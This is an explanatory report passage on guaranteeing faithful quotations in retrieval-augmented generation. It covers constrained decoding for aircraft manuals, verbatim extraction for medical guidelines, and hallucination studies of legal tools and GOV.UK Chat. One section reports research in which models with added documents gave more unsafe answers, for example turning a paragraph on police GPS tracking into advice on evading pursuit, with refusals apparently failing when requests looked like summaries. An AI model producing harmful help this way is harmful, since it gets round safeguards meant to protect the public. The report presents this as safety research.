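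Extracted text can mislead even without a generated heading. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) identifies five types of faults in summaries made entirely of copied sentences. These include pronouns that no longer refer to the right person or thing and sentences separated from the ones they depend on. For example, "It should be stopped immediately" is dangerous if the summary leaves out the previous sentence, which named the drug.

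*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) applied VerbatimRAG to more than 114,000 research papers on language technology. Its best extractor is a small model that labels each token of a passage as relevant or not. The model cannot write new words, so software can extract the spans it labels as relevant.

The researchers tested several extractors on 100 pairs of a search query and a passage. They had marked the relevant text themselves and found none in 53 of the passages. Their small model reached a word precision of 65.4% and a recall of 45.4%, giving an F1 of 53.6%. The best large language model, GLM-5, had a precision of 44.5% and a recall of 53.8%. Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged longer extracts, raised recall to 73.0% but lowered precision to 34.2%.

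The small model returned nothing for 60 of the passages, while Mistral Small returned nothing for only 35. This tendency is useful in a search tool, where the reader can try another query, but the small model would be a poor choice for a treatment guideline because it missed more than half of the relevant words. The test had only 20 queries, and the researchers could not properly measure how far annotators agreed on what was relevant. The phrase "hallucination-free question answering" in the paper's title is accurate only in that the system does not invent the text it extracts.

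### Moving to a new model or new guidelines

A hospital can replace the language model and keep the verbatim guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the lookup. The new model only has to return references in a form the software can read. The hospital still has to test how well the new model selects lines. Given the same NICE questions and prompt, GPT-5 mini's LINES answers were about twice as long as the other two models' answers. A useful test would include questions with similar-looking lines, such as the two zelparin doses for kidney disease, and questions that the guideline does not answer.

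New documents require more preparation. The guarantee covers only the text stored in the system, and converting a PDF can introduce errors. If the conversion turns "0.5 mg" into "5 mg", the system will quote the wrong dose. Ive and colleagues cleaned their converted guidelines by hand in both studies. They also left out flowcharts and tables, so one LINES answer about discharging a patient with a kidney stone lacked the limits on the stone's size and position, which were in a separate table.

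The developer also has to decide where each selectable piece begins and ends. The NICE lines average only about six words, so one recommendation may run over several lines, and a model that selects only some of them could leave out a qualifying condition. Longer pieces avoid this but include more unnecessary text.

Guideline updates need similar care, because if the model reads one edition and the software looks up line 12 in the next, the doctor may receive a genuine line on a different subject. Including the edition in each reference would prevent this, as long as the software keeps the old edition or rejects references to it.

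A trained extractor may need new training. Kovács and colleagues found that training on existing question-answering data from other sources worked poorly for hospital records, so they generated 3,915 synthetic notes. Recski and colleagues also trained a general extractor on several kinds of documents. It reached an F1 of 46.3% on their research papers, about seven points below the specialised extractor. Prompted language models don't need this training, but a hospital still needs clinicians to write questions about its own guidelines and check which lines the answers leave out.

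## Aircraft maintenance: quotations enforced during generation

A mechanic who asks how tight to make a bolt needs a number from the aircraft's approved manual. A chatbot could print the whole line from the manual, as the hospital systems do, or write its own sentence and quote only the critical words. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe a way to write the second kind of answer. They work at the University of Toulouse and at Airbus Protect, an Airbus subsidiary. They point out that maintenance crews must follow certified documents so strictly that even a paraphrase may break the rules.

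The method is called Constrained Hybrid Decoding, or CHyD. *Decoding* means choosing tokens from the probabilities that a language model produces. CHyD lets the model write freely outside quotations, but inside them it permits only tokens that continue a passage of the source word for word. CHyD checks each token before adding it to the answer, whereas the hospital systems insert approved text after the model has made its selection.

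### How CHyD restricts a quotation

The prompt contains an instruction to put evidence in square brackets, with one or two examples. In standard mode, the model generates text as usual. The software switches to extraction mode when the model produces "[" and back to standard mode when the model produces "]". One answer can contain several quotations from different passages.

Let *S* be the tokens written since the opening bracket and *C* the passages that the retriever has supplied. The set of allowed next tokens is:

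*F* = all tokens *v* for which *S* followed by *v* appears as an unbroken run in some passage of *C*

To find these tokens quickly, the software builds a *suffix tree*, an index that lets a quotation start at any token of the source. Smart Reply's prefix tree was stricter because it allowed only complete replies.

The model gives every token a raw score, or *logit*, written *l*(*v*). In extraction mode, CHyD changes the scores with a *mask*:

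*l*′(*v*) = *l*(*v*) if *v* is in *F* or *v* is "]"; otherwise *l*′(*v*) = −∞

A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score. A masked token has a score of −∞, which makes its probability zero, so the model can never choose it. The software also prevents the model from ending its answer inside a quotation, and it closes the quotation itself if the model reaches the end of the passage.

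Suppose a manual contains the line "Tighten the wheel bolts to 45 Nm". (Nm stands for newton metres, the unit of torque, or turning force.) The model has written "Tighten the wheel bolts to [" and now has to choose the next token:

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking, if "40" is nowhere in the source | After masking, if "40" occurs elsewhere in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40" | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
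| "45" | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| "]" | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

If the source does not contain "40", the mask removes the wrong number, and the software divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.45. A soft constraint that cut the weight of "40" to a tenth would still leave it with a probability of about 0.11.

If the manual also contains the line "Inspect the bolts after 40 flight hours", "40" keeps its probability of 0.55, because any token in the source is allowed at the start of a quotation. The model can then close the bracket and finish the sentence itself, producing "Tighten the wheel bolts to [40] Nm", which gives the wrong torque even though the "40" is a genuine quotation.

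A longer quotation would have prevented this. If the model had opened the bracket before "Tighten", the software would have blocked "40", because the manual never has that number after "Tighten the wheel bolts to".

### What the tests measured

Signé and colleagues tested CHyD on four sets of questions:

| Dataset | Subject | Questions | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Medicine | 2,816 | A sentence containing the correct multiple-choice option |
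| MESAQA | Medicine | 2,999 | A free-form explanation |
| QuoteSum | General knowledge | 451 | A summary with quotations from several passages |
| SEMAeroSQuAD | Aeronautics and space | 1,420 | A sentence containing a quotation |

The study used three small open-weight models to compare CHyD with two other methods, SEMQA and NEST. SEMQA uses the same brackets as CHyD but lets the model write the quotations without a mask. NEST copies pieces of the source, mainly to produce text faster.

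The next table gives averages over the four datasets. "Verbatim" is the share of quotations that appear word for word in the source. "Exact match" measures how often the quoted text is identical to the reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words. ROUGE-L compares the wording of the full answer with a reference, so it is a rough measure of fluency.

| Model | Method | Verbatim | Exact match | F1 | ROUGE-L |
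|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | NEST | 96.4% | 4.0% | 23.9% | 42.1% |
| | SEMQA | 84.0% | 20.1% | 37.4% | 44.7% |
| | CHyD | 100.0% | 21.4% | 36.8% | 44.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo | NEST | 91.3% | 9.5% | 28.9% | 40.9% |
| | SEMQA | 63.9% | 24.1% | 47.5% | 43.5% |
| | CHyD | 98.5% | 28.4% | 47.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | NEST | 99.0% | 5.3% | 22.7% | 46.6% |
| | SEMQA | 87.1% | 32.8% | 51.6% | 47.2% |
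| | CHyD | 100.0% | 32.6% | 49.2% | 46.1% |

CHyD made nearly all quotations exact with little loss of fluency, and Mistral-Nemo's ROUGE-L rose slightly. The effect on correctness was mixed. Mistral-Nemo's exact match on MedMCQA rose from 30.9% to 41.5%, the clearest gain, but the average F1 fell slightly for all three models.

In NEST's results, exact copying was a poor indicator of correctness. With Qwen3, 99.0% of its quotations were verbatim, but only 5.3% matched the reference answer. In one published example, 117 aircraft flew without meeting safety rules, according to the source. NEST answered 11, copying the second digit from the source.

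The models tested are also poor at copying text by current standards. Most of the models in Zhang and colleagues' test copied almost perfectly without a mask, so CHyD would have fewer errors to prevent in them, though it would still guarantee accurate copying.

### Wikipedia questions instead of maintenance manuals

None of the four datasets comes from a maintenance manual. Signé and colleagues made SEMAeroSQuAD by selecting questions about aeronautics and space from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They kept the original short answers and had Gemini 2.5 write a sentence containing each one. One question is what supplemented radar in the 1980s, and the answer is "optronics". Such questions do not test whether a system can handle a manual's warnings, tables and part numbers.

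The abstract reports that exact extraction with existing methods falls below 40% "in technical domains". That figure comes from SEMQA with Mistral-Nemo on MESAQA, a medical dataset, where 37.1% of the quotations were exact. On the aeronautics questions, SEMQA's lowest score was 74.7%, and its scores with the other two models were always above 93%.

The models received the correct passage with each aeronautics question, and in a harder version they also received four irrelevant ones. In that version, Mistral-Nemo's F1 was 51.6% with SEMQA but only 39.0% with CHyD. This loss doesn't show in the averages over all four datasets, but it matters because a real retriever often returns irrelevant passages too.

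The researchers included DistilBERT for comparison, a small model that can only mark where an answer starts and ends, not write a sentence around it. It matched the reference exactly on 66.2% of the aeronautics questions when given only the correct passage, while CHyD's best result was 40.0%. DistilBERT may have had an unfair advantage, because it was trained on SQuAD 1.1, whose questions are included in SQuAD 2.0. On the two medical datasets, it matched the reference only about 2% and 1% of the time.

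About a quarter of the aeronautics questions have no answer in the passage, and the models were prompted to reply "No answer" to these. Signé and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.88 for this task and describe the models' ability to abstain as strong. But the score treats answerable questions as the class to detect, so a program that answered every question would get 0.86. The published figures imply that with CHyD and only one passage, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 declined about 55% of the unanswerable questions and Mistral-Nemo about 30%. Mistral-Nemo's rate fell to about 20% with the irrelevant passages added. SEMQA had much the same problem. A mechanic who asked a question the manual did not cover would therefore often have received an answer, possibly one containing an exact quotation.

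CHyD is also slower. It averaged less than a second with one passage per aeronautics question but more than four seconds with five, while SEMQA stayed below one second. The researchers link the delay to the number of quotations, but these results suggest that the amount of source text matters too. A better index might reduce the delay. *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) describes a similar mask that uses a compressed index of the whole document collection, and finding the allowed tokens takes the same time regardless of the collection's size.

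### Text that the mask does not check

CHyD can enforce the wording only after the software has detected the opening bracket. Sometimes a model writes a token such as "[S", which combines the bracket with the first letter of the quotation. The software doesn't recognise this token as the switch, so the model writes the quotation without a mask. Signé and colleagues think rare cases like this explain CHyD's remaining errors. They suggest training the model to use special switching tokens. Software could also compare the finished quotations with the source, which would add an external control to the built-in constraint.

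The model may also state a fact outside the brackets. For example, it could write "Tighten the bolts to 40 Nm, as the manual [requires]", and the guarantee would cover only the word "requires".

Even when a quotation contains the answer, the sentence around it can overstate the source. According to one test passage, the US aviation regulator had replaced a preference for trained candidates with a personality test open to "anyone irrespective of experience". The question was who could now be an air traffic controller. SEMQA's answer included a made-up quotation, "anyone in the general public". CHyD's answer quoted "anyone" correctly but stated that anyone could be a controller, when the passage says only that anyone could take the test. This mistake was already implied in the question, and the mask did not prevent it because the claim was outside the brackets.

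### "Exceed 45 Nm"

The guarantee becomes weaker as quotations get shorter. Suppose the manual says, "Do not exceed 45 Nm." The model may answer:

"The torque must [exceed 45 Nm]."

The mask allows every token of this quotation, because "exceed 45 Nm" appears word for word in the source. The quotation would also count as a success in the share of verbatim quotations, the measure on which CHyD scored almost 100%. But the answer reverses the instruction, and a mechanic who followed it could overtighten and damage the bolt.

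CHyD lets a quotation begin and end at almost any token, so a passage of *n* tokens contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 possible quotations, counting repeated wording separately. The aeronautics passages average about 166 tokens, which gives 13,861 possible quotations. If quotations had to be whole sentences, a passage of that length with seven sentences would contain only 28. Many language models split numbers into separate digits, and with such a model CHyD could quote "5 Nm" from "45 Nm".

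A minimum length would exclude some of these fragments. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar mask that required quotations of 20 to 512 characters. That minimum would exclude "exceed 45 Nm", which has 12 characters, but not "exceed 45 Nm when tightening the wheel bolts".

Requiring whole sentences would keep the "not", and software could enforce this by allowing brackets only at sentence boundaries. But the model could then no longer fit a quotation inside its own sentence, and being able to do so is the main reason to use CHyD instead of line numbers. The meaning of a whole sentence can also depend on the sentences around it, as in the painkiller leaflet.

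Yeginbergen and colleagues also measured how well the quotations overlapped with the correct evidence. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 12.8 out of 100 with an instruction alone to 55.1 with the mask. On biomedical questions it rose from 6.2 to only 17.4, so the model usually quoted the wrong text, even though it quoted it exactly. The position of the documents also seemed to influence which text it quoted, because 81.8% of the biomedical citations pointed to the first two of five documents.

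### Other uses of masks

In 2022, DeepMind's GopherCite already combined free text with quotations that a decoding constraint forced to be exact, although Signé and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no system before theirs did so. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how GopherCite generated a claim in free text, followed by a document title and a supporting quotation, while a mask kept the quotation identical to the source. Without the mask, its largest model copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time after a first round of fine-tuning. CHyD differs mainly in placing quotations inside the answer's sentences, and it needs no special training.

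Human raters judged GopherCite's answers to factual questions both plausible and supported 80% of the time, but Menick and colleagues warned that the model could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

Programmers more often use masks to enforce a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. A grammar might require a date to have the form "2026-09-14", or a program to close every bracket it opens. In *grammar-constrained decoding*, a parser reads the text so far and determines which tokens can still lead to a valid string, and the mask removes the others. CHyD works the same way, except that the retrieved passages determine what is valid inside the brackets.

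A grammar can guarantee that a maintenance record has a number in its torque field, but not that the number is correct. CHyD's constraint guarantees more, because the quoted words must at least occur in the source.

### How masking changes a model's choices

Masking can also make the content of an answer worse. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show this in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* with a grammar for strings of five binary digits. The 17 valid strings are 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1.

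Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, calculate how masking affects a model that assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 at every step. Each of the 17 strings should then have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. With masking, both digits are allowed at the first step, so the model starts with 0 half the time. Every later digit must then be 0, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

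Park and colleagues asked a language model for a binary string ending in 1. Without the grammar mask, about 90% of its strings did. With the mask, every string satisfied the grammar but only 30% ended in 1, because the model often started with 0 and could then produce only 00000.

The mask makes this mistake because it asks only whether a token can lead to a valid string, not how likely the model is to write one after it. To preserve the model's preferences among valid strings, each step would need this formula:

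*Q*(next token) ∝ *P*(next token) × *c*

Here *P* is the model's own probability, ∝ means "proportional to", and *c* is the probability that the model would finish with a valid string if it continued freely after that token. Masking replaces *c* with 1 whenever a valid ending exists. In the example with equal probabilities, *c* is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. Multiplying by these values gives the correct probabilities for the first digit, 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1.

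For a real model, calculating *c* would mean adding the probabilities of an enormous number of continuations. Park and colleagues instead developed ASAp, which generates many samples and uses the dead ends it finds to improve its estimates of *c*. In 2,000 attempts at one programming problem, ASAp found a correct solution 1,588 times and ordinary masking only 12 times. On another problem, masking found 363 correct solutions and ASAp only 69. ASAp can also be very slow. Özgü and colleagues report that it took about 84 minutes to produce one database query with a full SQL grammar.

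The paper's own method, SHIM, trains a small model in advance to estimate *c* from the parser's state. On 12 of 14 grammars, one version of SHIM stayed closer to the language model's preferences than ordinary masking did. It averaged 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. SHIM reweights only the tokens that the mask allows, so it keeps the hard constraint.

The same distortion can affect quotations. Suppose another manual contains the instructions "Tighten the cover screws to 12 Nm. The wheel bolts need 45 Nm." The model starts the quotation with "[Tighten the", and its most likely next word is "wheel". CHyD blocks that word because only "cover" follows "Tighten the" in this manual. The model may then continue with "cover screws to 12 Nm" and quote the wrong instruction exactly.

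Unlike the binary grammar, CHyD always lets the model end a quotation by closing the bracket. But the model can then write the rest of the instruction without any check. In the table for "40" and "45", masking also raised the probability of "]" from 0.05 to 0.11. The mask therefore makes a quotation more likely to end where the model was about to depart from the source.

SHIM would be hard to use here because CHyD's allowed text changes with every question, and SHIM needs 1,000 samples and up to five minutes of training for each grammar. That training is worthwhile if a company uses the same grammar for thousands of requests.

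A simpler remedy is to let the model write the whole answer freely, compare its quotations with the source, and start again if any is wrong. If the software retries until an answer passes, this external control preserves the relative probabilities the model gives to valid answers. If 97% of quotations are exact and errors are independent, an answer with five quotations takes about 1.2 attempts on average. At the 63.9% that Mistral-Nemo achieved with SEMQA, it would take more than nine. Masking is therefore most useful with models that copy badly, or where the system has no time for a second attempt.

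### Which generators can use it

CHyD needs access to the scores of all possible next tokens and must be able to change them before a token is selected. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can provide this access. Ready-made software is available for enforcing grammars. One example is Guidance, which Microsoft says works with most open-source models that can run locally.

A customer who uses a model through a company's online service usually cannot change all of the model's scores. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out OpenAI's service at the time for this reason. The provider can apply masks on its own servers, but the customer can then use only the constraints the provider supports. An airline using such a service could still use the lookup method from the hospital systems or check quotations after generation,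 since both need only the finished text.

The mask also requires the model to write from left to right. A system that revises a whole paragraph at once would need another way to enforce quotations.

Replacing one open-weight model with another requires no retraining, but the software must rebuild its index with the new model's tokens and recognise every token that can open a quotation. Mistral-Nemo's lower score shows why this needs testing. Like the hospitals, the airline would also have to retest the model's choice of quotations.

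New manuals are easier to add, because CHyD builds its index from the passages the retriever supplies. However, it cannot detect whether those passages are current. If the retriever returns a passage from a superseded edition, CHyD will quote the old torque value exactly.

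## Law and government: chatbots that rewrite approved documents

Someone who asks a government website about help with childcare may need facts from separate pages on tax, benefits and working hours. A system that only quotes would print passages from each page and leave the reader to work out how they fit together. A RAG chatbot can write one answer in plain English and apply the rules to the reader's situation. Lawyers have a similar need, because the answer to a legal question may depend on a statute and several court decisions.

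Law and government both have good source material. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate American legal research with their collections of statutes and cases. British civil servants write the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. People have approved these documents, but not the answers that a model writes from them.

### Where errors enter

Suppose a government website describes a grant for insulating a house. The current page for homeowners reads, "You can claim up to £2,000. Apply before the work starts." The page for landlords gives a limit of £5,000, and last year's page for homeowners gives £1,500. A homeowner asks how much she can claim and when to apply.

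| What goes wrong | The chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| The retriever finds last year's page | "You can claim up to £1,500." |
| The model misreads the current page | "You can claim up to £2,000 once the work has started." |
| The model merges two pages | "You can claim up to £5,000. Apply before the work starts." |
| The model adds something from its training | "You can claim up to £2,000. Payment takes six weeks." |

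An editor who rechecked the pages would find no mistakes in them. Removing last year's page would prevent the £1,500 answer, but the other errors arise after the retriever has found the right page. Telling the model to use only the pages would be a soft constraint, so it might not prevent the claim about payment.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters launched RAG chatbots for lawyers between October 2023 and January 2024. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" (a *hallucination* is a falsehood that a language model presents as fact). The companies published no evidence for such claims, so *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of the products.

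The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, registered 202 questions publicly before the test so they could not later favour questions the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that varied between jurisdictions or had changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

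They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, so a true statement that cited the wrong case was a hallucination. They counted refusals, and correct answers without citations for their key points, as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
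| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in nearly half of its complete answers, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. The two seem equally reliable only when incomplete answers are included in the total. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, while the other two also searched cases and statutes. The smaller collection reduced its coverage and did not make its answers more trustworthy.

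Magesh and colleagues compared the wrong answers with the documents each product had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for instance, Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. Westlaw more often found relevant documents but drew wrong conclusions from them, with reasoning errors in 61% of its hallucinations. It cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had decided. In another answer, it attributed a company's promise to the court that had described the promise.

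Some errors came from genuine documents that no longer applied. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case as good law and cited the later decision that had overruled it. A legal collection has to contain overruled cases because lawyers need to read them, so an approved document can be authentic and still be an unsafe basis for an answer.

A fourth person graded 48 answers independently and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates do not measure how often the products failed in everyday use. Magesh and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 with the same headline figures, which still describe products from spring 2024.

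### Later tests of legal tools

By January 2025, when LexisNexis introduced its newer assistant, Protégé, the company was promising only to reduce hallucinations, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. A lawyer who had quoted the company's earlier promise in court to defend relying on Lexis+ AI was fined $3,500.

In July 2025, the testing company Vals AI put 200 questions from law firms to four products for *VLAIR* (2025). Three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The specialist tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their cited sources, so their legal databases seem to have improved the citations more than the answers. All four products had higher overall scores (74% to 78%) than lawyers working without generative AI (69%).

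These scores cannot be compared directly with Stanford's, because Vals AI gave partial credit and made retrieval easier by specifying which jurisdiction to search. Scores fell by 14 points on average when a question involved several jurisdictions. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that all the market leaders were missing, so the test does not show whether the successors of the products in the Stanford study have improved.

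A more recent study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), compared eight RAG systems on 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 about a civil code in French. It split each answer into claims and checked whether the evidence supported each one. One of the best systems combined GPT-5 with BM25, a retriever that matches keywords. About 1.5% of its claims about the GDPR lacked support, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim.

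The difference comes mostly from the length of the answers. If an answer makes *m* claims and each has an independent chance *h* of being unsupported, then:

*P*(at least one unsupported claim) = 1 − (1 − *h*)*ᵐ*

The GDPR answers averaged 18 claims, and the formula predicts that 24% of answers that long contain a fault. On the civil code, the same system averaged 7.5 claims per answer, and 1.2% of the claims were unsupported. The formula predicts faults in 8.7% of these answers, and 8.3% had one. Shorter answers would therefore be wrong less often, although they might leave out more.

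Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. The looser rate should include these claims too, but for this system the strict rate was 16.6% of the answers on the civil code, twice the looser rate. This makes the strict figures hard to interpret.

On 142 further questions written by a legal expert, the same system's rates rose to 22.5% for the GDPR and 33.8% for the civil code. All six systems in that test did worst on GDPR questions with a false premise. One question in the original set was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The law has no such requirement, but many systems explained how to comply with it. In the Stanford study, by contrast, accuracy was highest on false-premise questions.

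### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from about 80,000 pages of British government guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built a prototype in July 2023. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes how colleagues from across government tried to break the system before GDS invited 1,000 people to use it. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but GDS acknowledged in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. In November 2024, GDS started a larger pilot for people who used the website to run a business.

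GDS then changed almost every part of the system. It explains most of the changes in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026):

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Filter pages before retrieval | To prefer current, authoritative guidance and exclude personal information |
| Split pages into sections and keep their headings | To preserve the context of each passage |
| Rank passages by document type as well as meaning | To bring up more current and relevant guidance |
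| Classify each question before answering | To turn away harmful questions and offer a way forward on requests for advice |
| Give partial answers | To help when GOV.UK covers only part of a question |
| Check both the question and the finished answer | To block inappropriate questions and unsuitable answers |
| Ask the user to clarify ambiguous questions | Some users in the web pilot had received no answer |

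*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) gives the reason for the clarifying questions and the main results of two pilots, one on the web and one in the GOV.UK app. More than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Experts and automated tools rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards for published content. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question, and GDS does not say how many of the others contained a false statement.

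The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of the questions within its scope received an accurate answer. The chatbot's developers reported the 88% and 90% figures. They also report that it beats popular AI assistants on government questions, but give no scores for those assistants.

The added checks take time. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average, and users in a test were more satisfied when answers came faster. GDS could display the words as the model produces them, but it would first have to redesign some of its safeguards, because a check that needs the finished answer cannot stop a sentence the user has already read.

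GDS made the chatbot available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). At launch it worked only in the app, and GDS planned to explore a web version.

Dan Neidle, founder of Tax Policy Associates, soon found errors. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that he asked whether a £1,000 rise from a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that the scheme "does not have an upper income limit", although parents can lose eligibility at £100,000. The answer alone doesn't show whether the retriever missed the rule or the model failed to use it. A parent who believed the answer could budget for childcare support that they would lose with their next pay rise.

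A true answer can also mislead. In *Government launches AI chatbot*, Which? reports asking the chatbot whether people start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year. The chatbot said no, which is correct because tax starts on the next penny, but someone trying to understand their payslip needs to be told that. Which? also notes that GDS offers no translations because it cannot yet guarantee their accuracy. Translating an answer would mean rewriting the approved text a second time, with no approved text in the new language to compare it with.

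### Inventions and omissions

An overall accuracy score does not separate what a model invents from what it leaves out. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted the two separately for summaries of medical consultations in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. The source for each summary is a transcript of the consultation, so retrieval cannot fail and any error comes from the rewriting.

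The researchers used 25 transcripts and 18 combinations of prompts and procedures, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
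| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Per note, omissions were nine times as common as inventions, and major omissions were more than three times as common as major inventions. The percentages differ by only about a factor of two because they are calculated from different totals. A filter that compared each sentence of the note with the transcript could catch inventions but would miss every omission.

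The results also depended heavily on the instructions. One revised prompt, with a more detailed template and style guide, reduced major inventions from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, though the fall in inventions could easily be chance. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note gave 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions, even though it seems like a sensible precaution. The overall rates therefore average good and bad designs and do not predict how a particular product will perform.

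Asgari and colleagues cite earlier estimates that notes written by people average at least one error and four omissions. A doctor who was at the consultation can also notice what a summary has left out, while officials who read a summary of someone else's interview are less likely to. In October 2026 Open Rights Group, the campaign group that published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, reported that the Home Office uses such summaries in every asylum decision. It found that experts had checked only 0.3% of those generated between April and July, and that spot checks showed higher error rates than the pilot.

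### Harmless documents, unsafe answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether adding approved documents makes a model less likely to give dangerous answers, using eleven language models and 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered first without documents and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia, which it was supposed to use as its only source. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers.

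Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with documents, and unsafe answers increased sharply. In 94.7% of cases none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer, so the researchers could also calculate the rate for harmless paragraphs alone:

| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With harmless documents | With at least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
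| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful documents were much more dangerous than harmless ones, but they were so rare that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came from harmless documents. Gemma's low rate is partly misleading because the model also refused 22% of harmless questions that Wikipedia could answer.

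An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found two patterns. Some models used harmless information for harmful purposes. For example, one model turned a paragraph on how police use GPS trackers to monitor vehicles into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. Other answers contained dangerous details from the model's training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that models learn to refuse questions asked without documents, and that a request to summarise sources looks too different to trigger the refusal.

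The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A classifier judged the answers, and it judged the documents with help from a second model. Still, a developer cannot assume that a model will refuse the same questions when documents are added. GOV.UK Chat therefore has a good reason to check questions before the model sees any pages.

### Can readers catch the errors?

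LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and GDS all let users check answers against the sources. A link guarantees much less than a verbatim quotation, because it shows only that the document exists. How much it helps depends on the error:

| Error | What the reader finds by following the links |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A missing page, which software could also detect |
| The answer contradicts its source | The correct statement, if the reader finds the right passage |
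| The answer leaves out a condition | The condition, if it is on the same page |
| A later decision has overruled the source | Possibly nothing wrong |
| The retriever missed the right page | Possibly nothing wrong |
| The claim has no citation | No link to follow |

In the Stanford study, Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software suppressed citations to overruled cases but left the sentences based on them. If so, a precaution against bad citations removed the reader's best clue that the answer relied on an overruled case.

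Real citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support their answers. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging each claim by whether its source supports it and has authority in the relevant place and time. A lawyer can make that judgement, but it takes much of the time the tool was supposed to save. In the Stanford study, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, and every proposition in them needed checking.

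Even lawyers do not always check AI output. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes court filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker includes cases in which people used ordinary chatbots, so it does not measure legal research tools alone.

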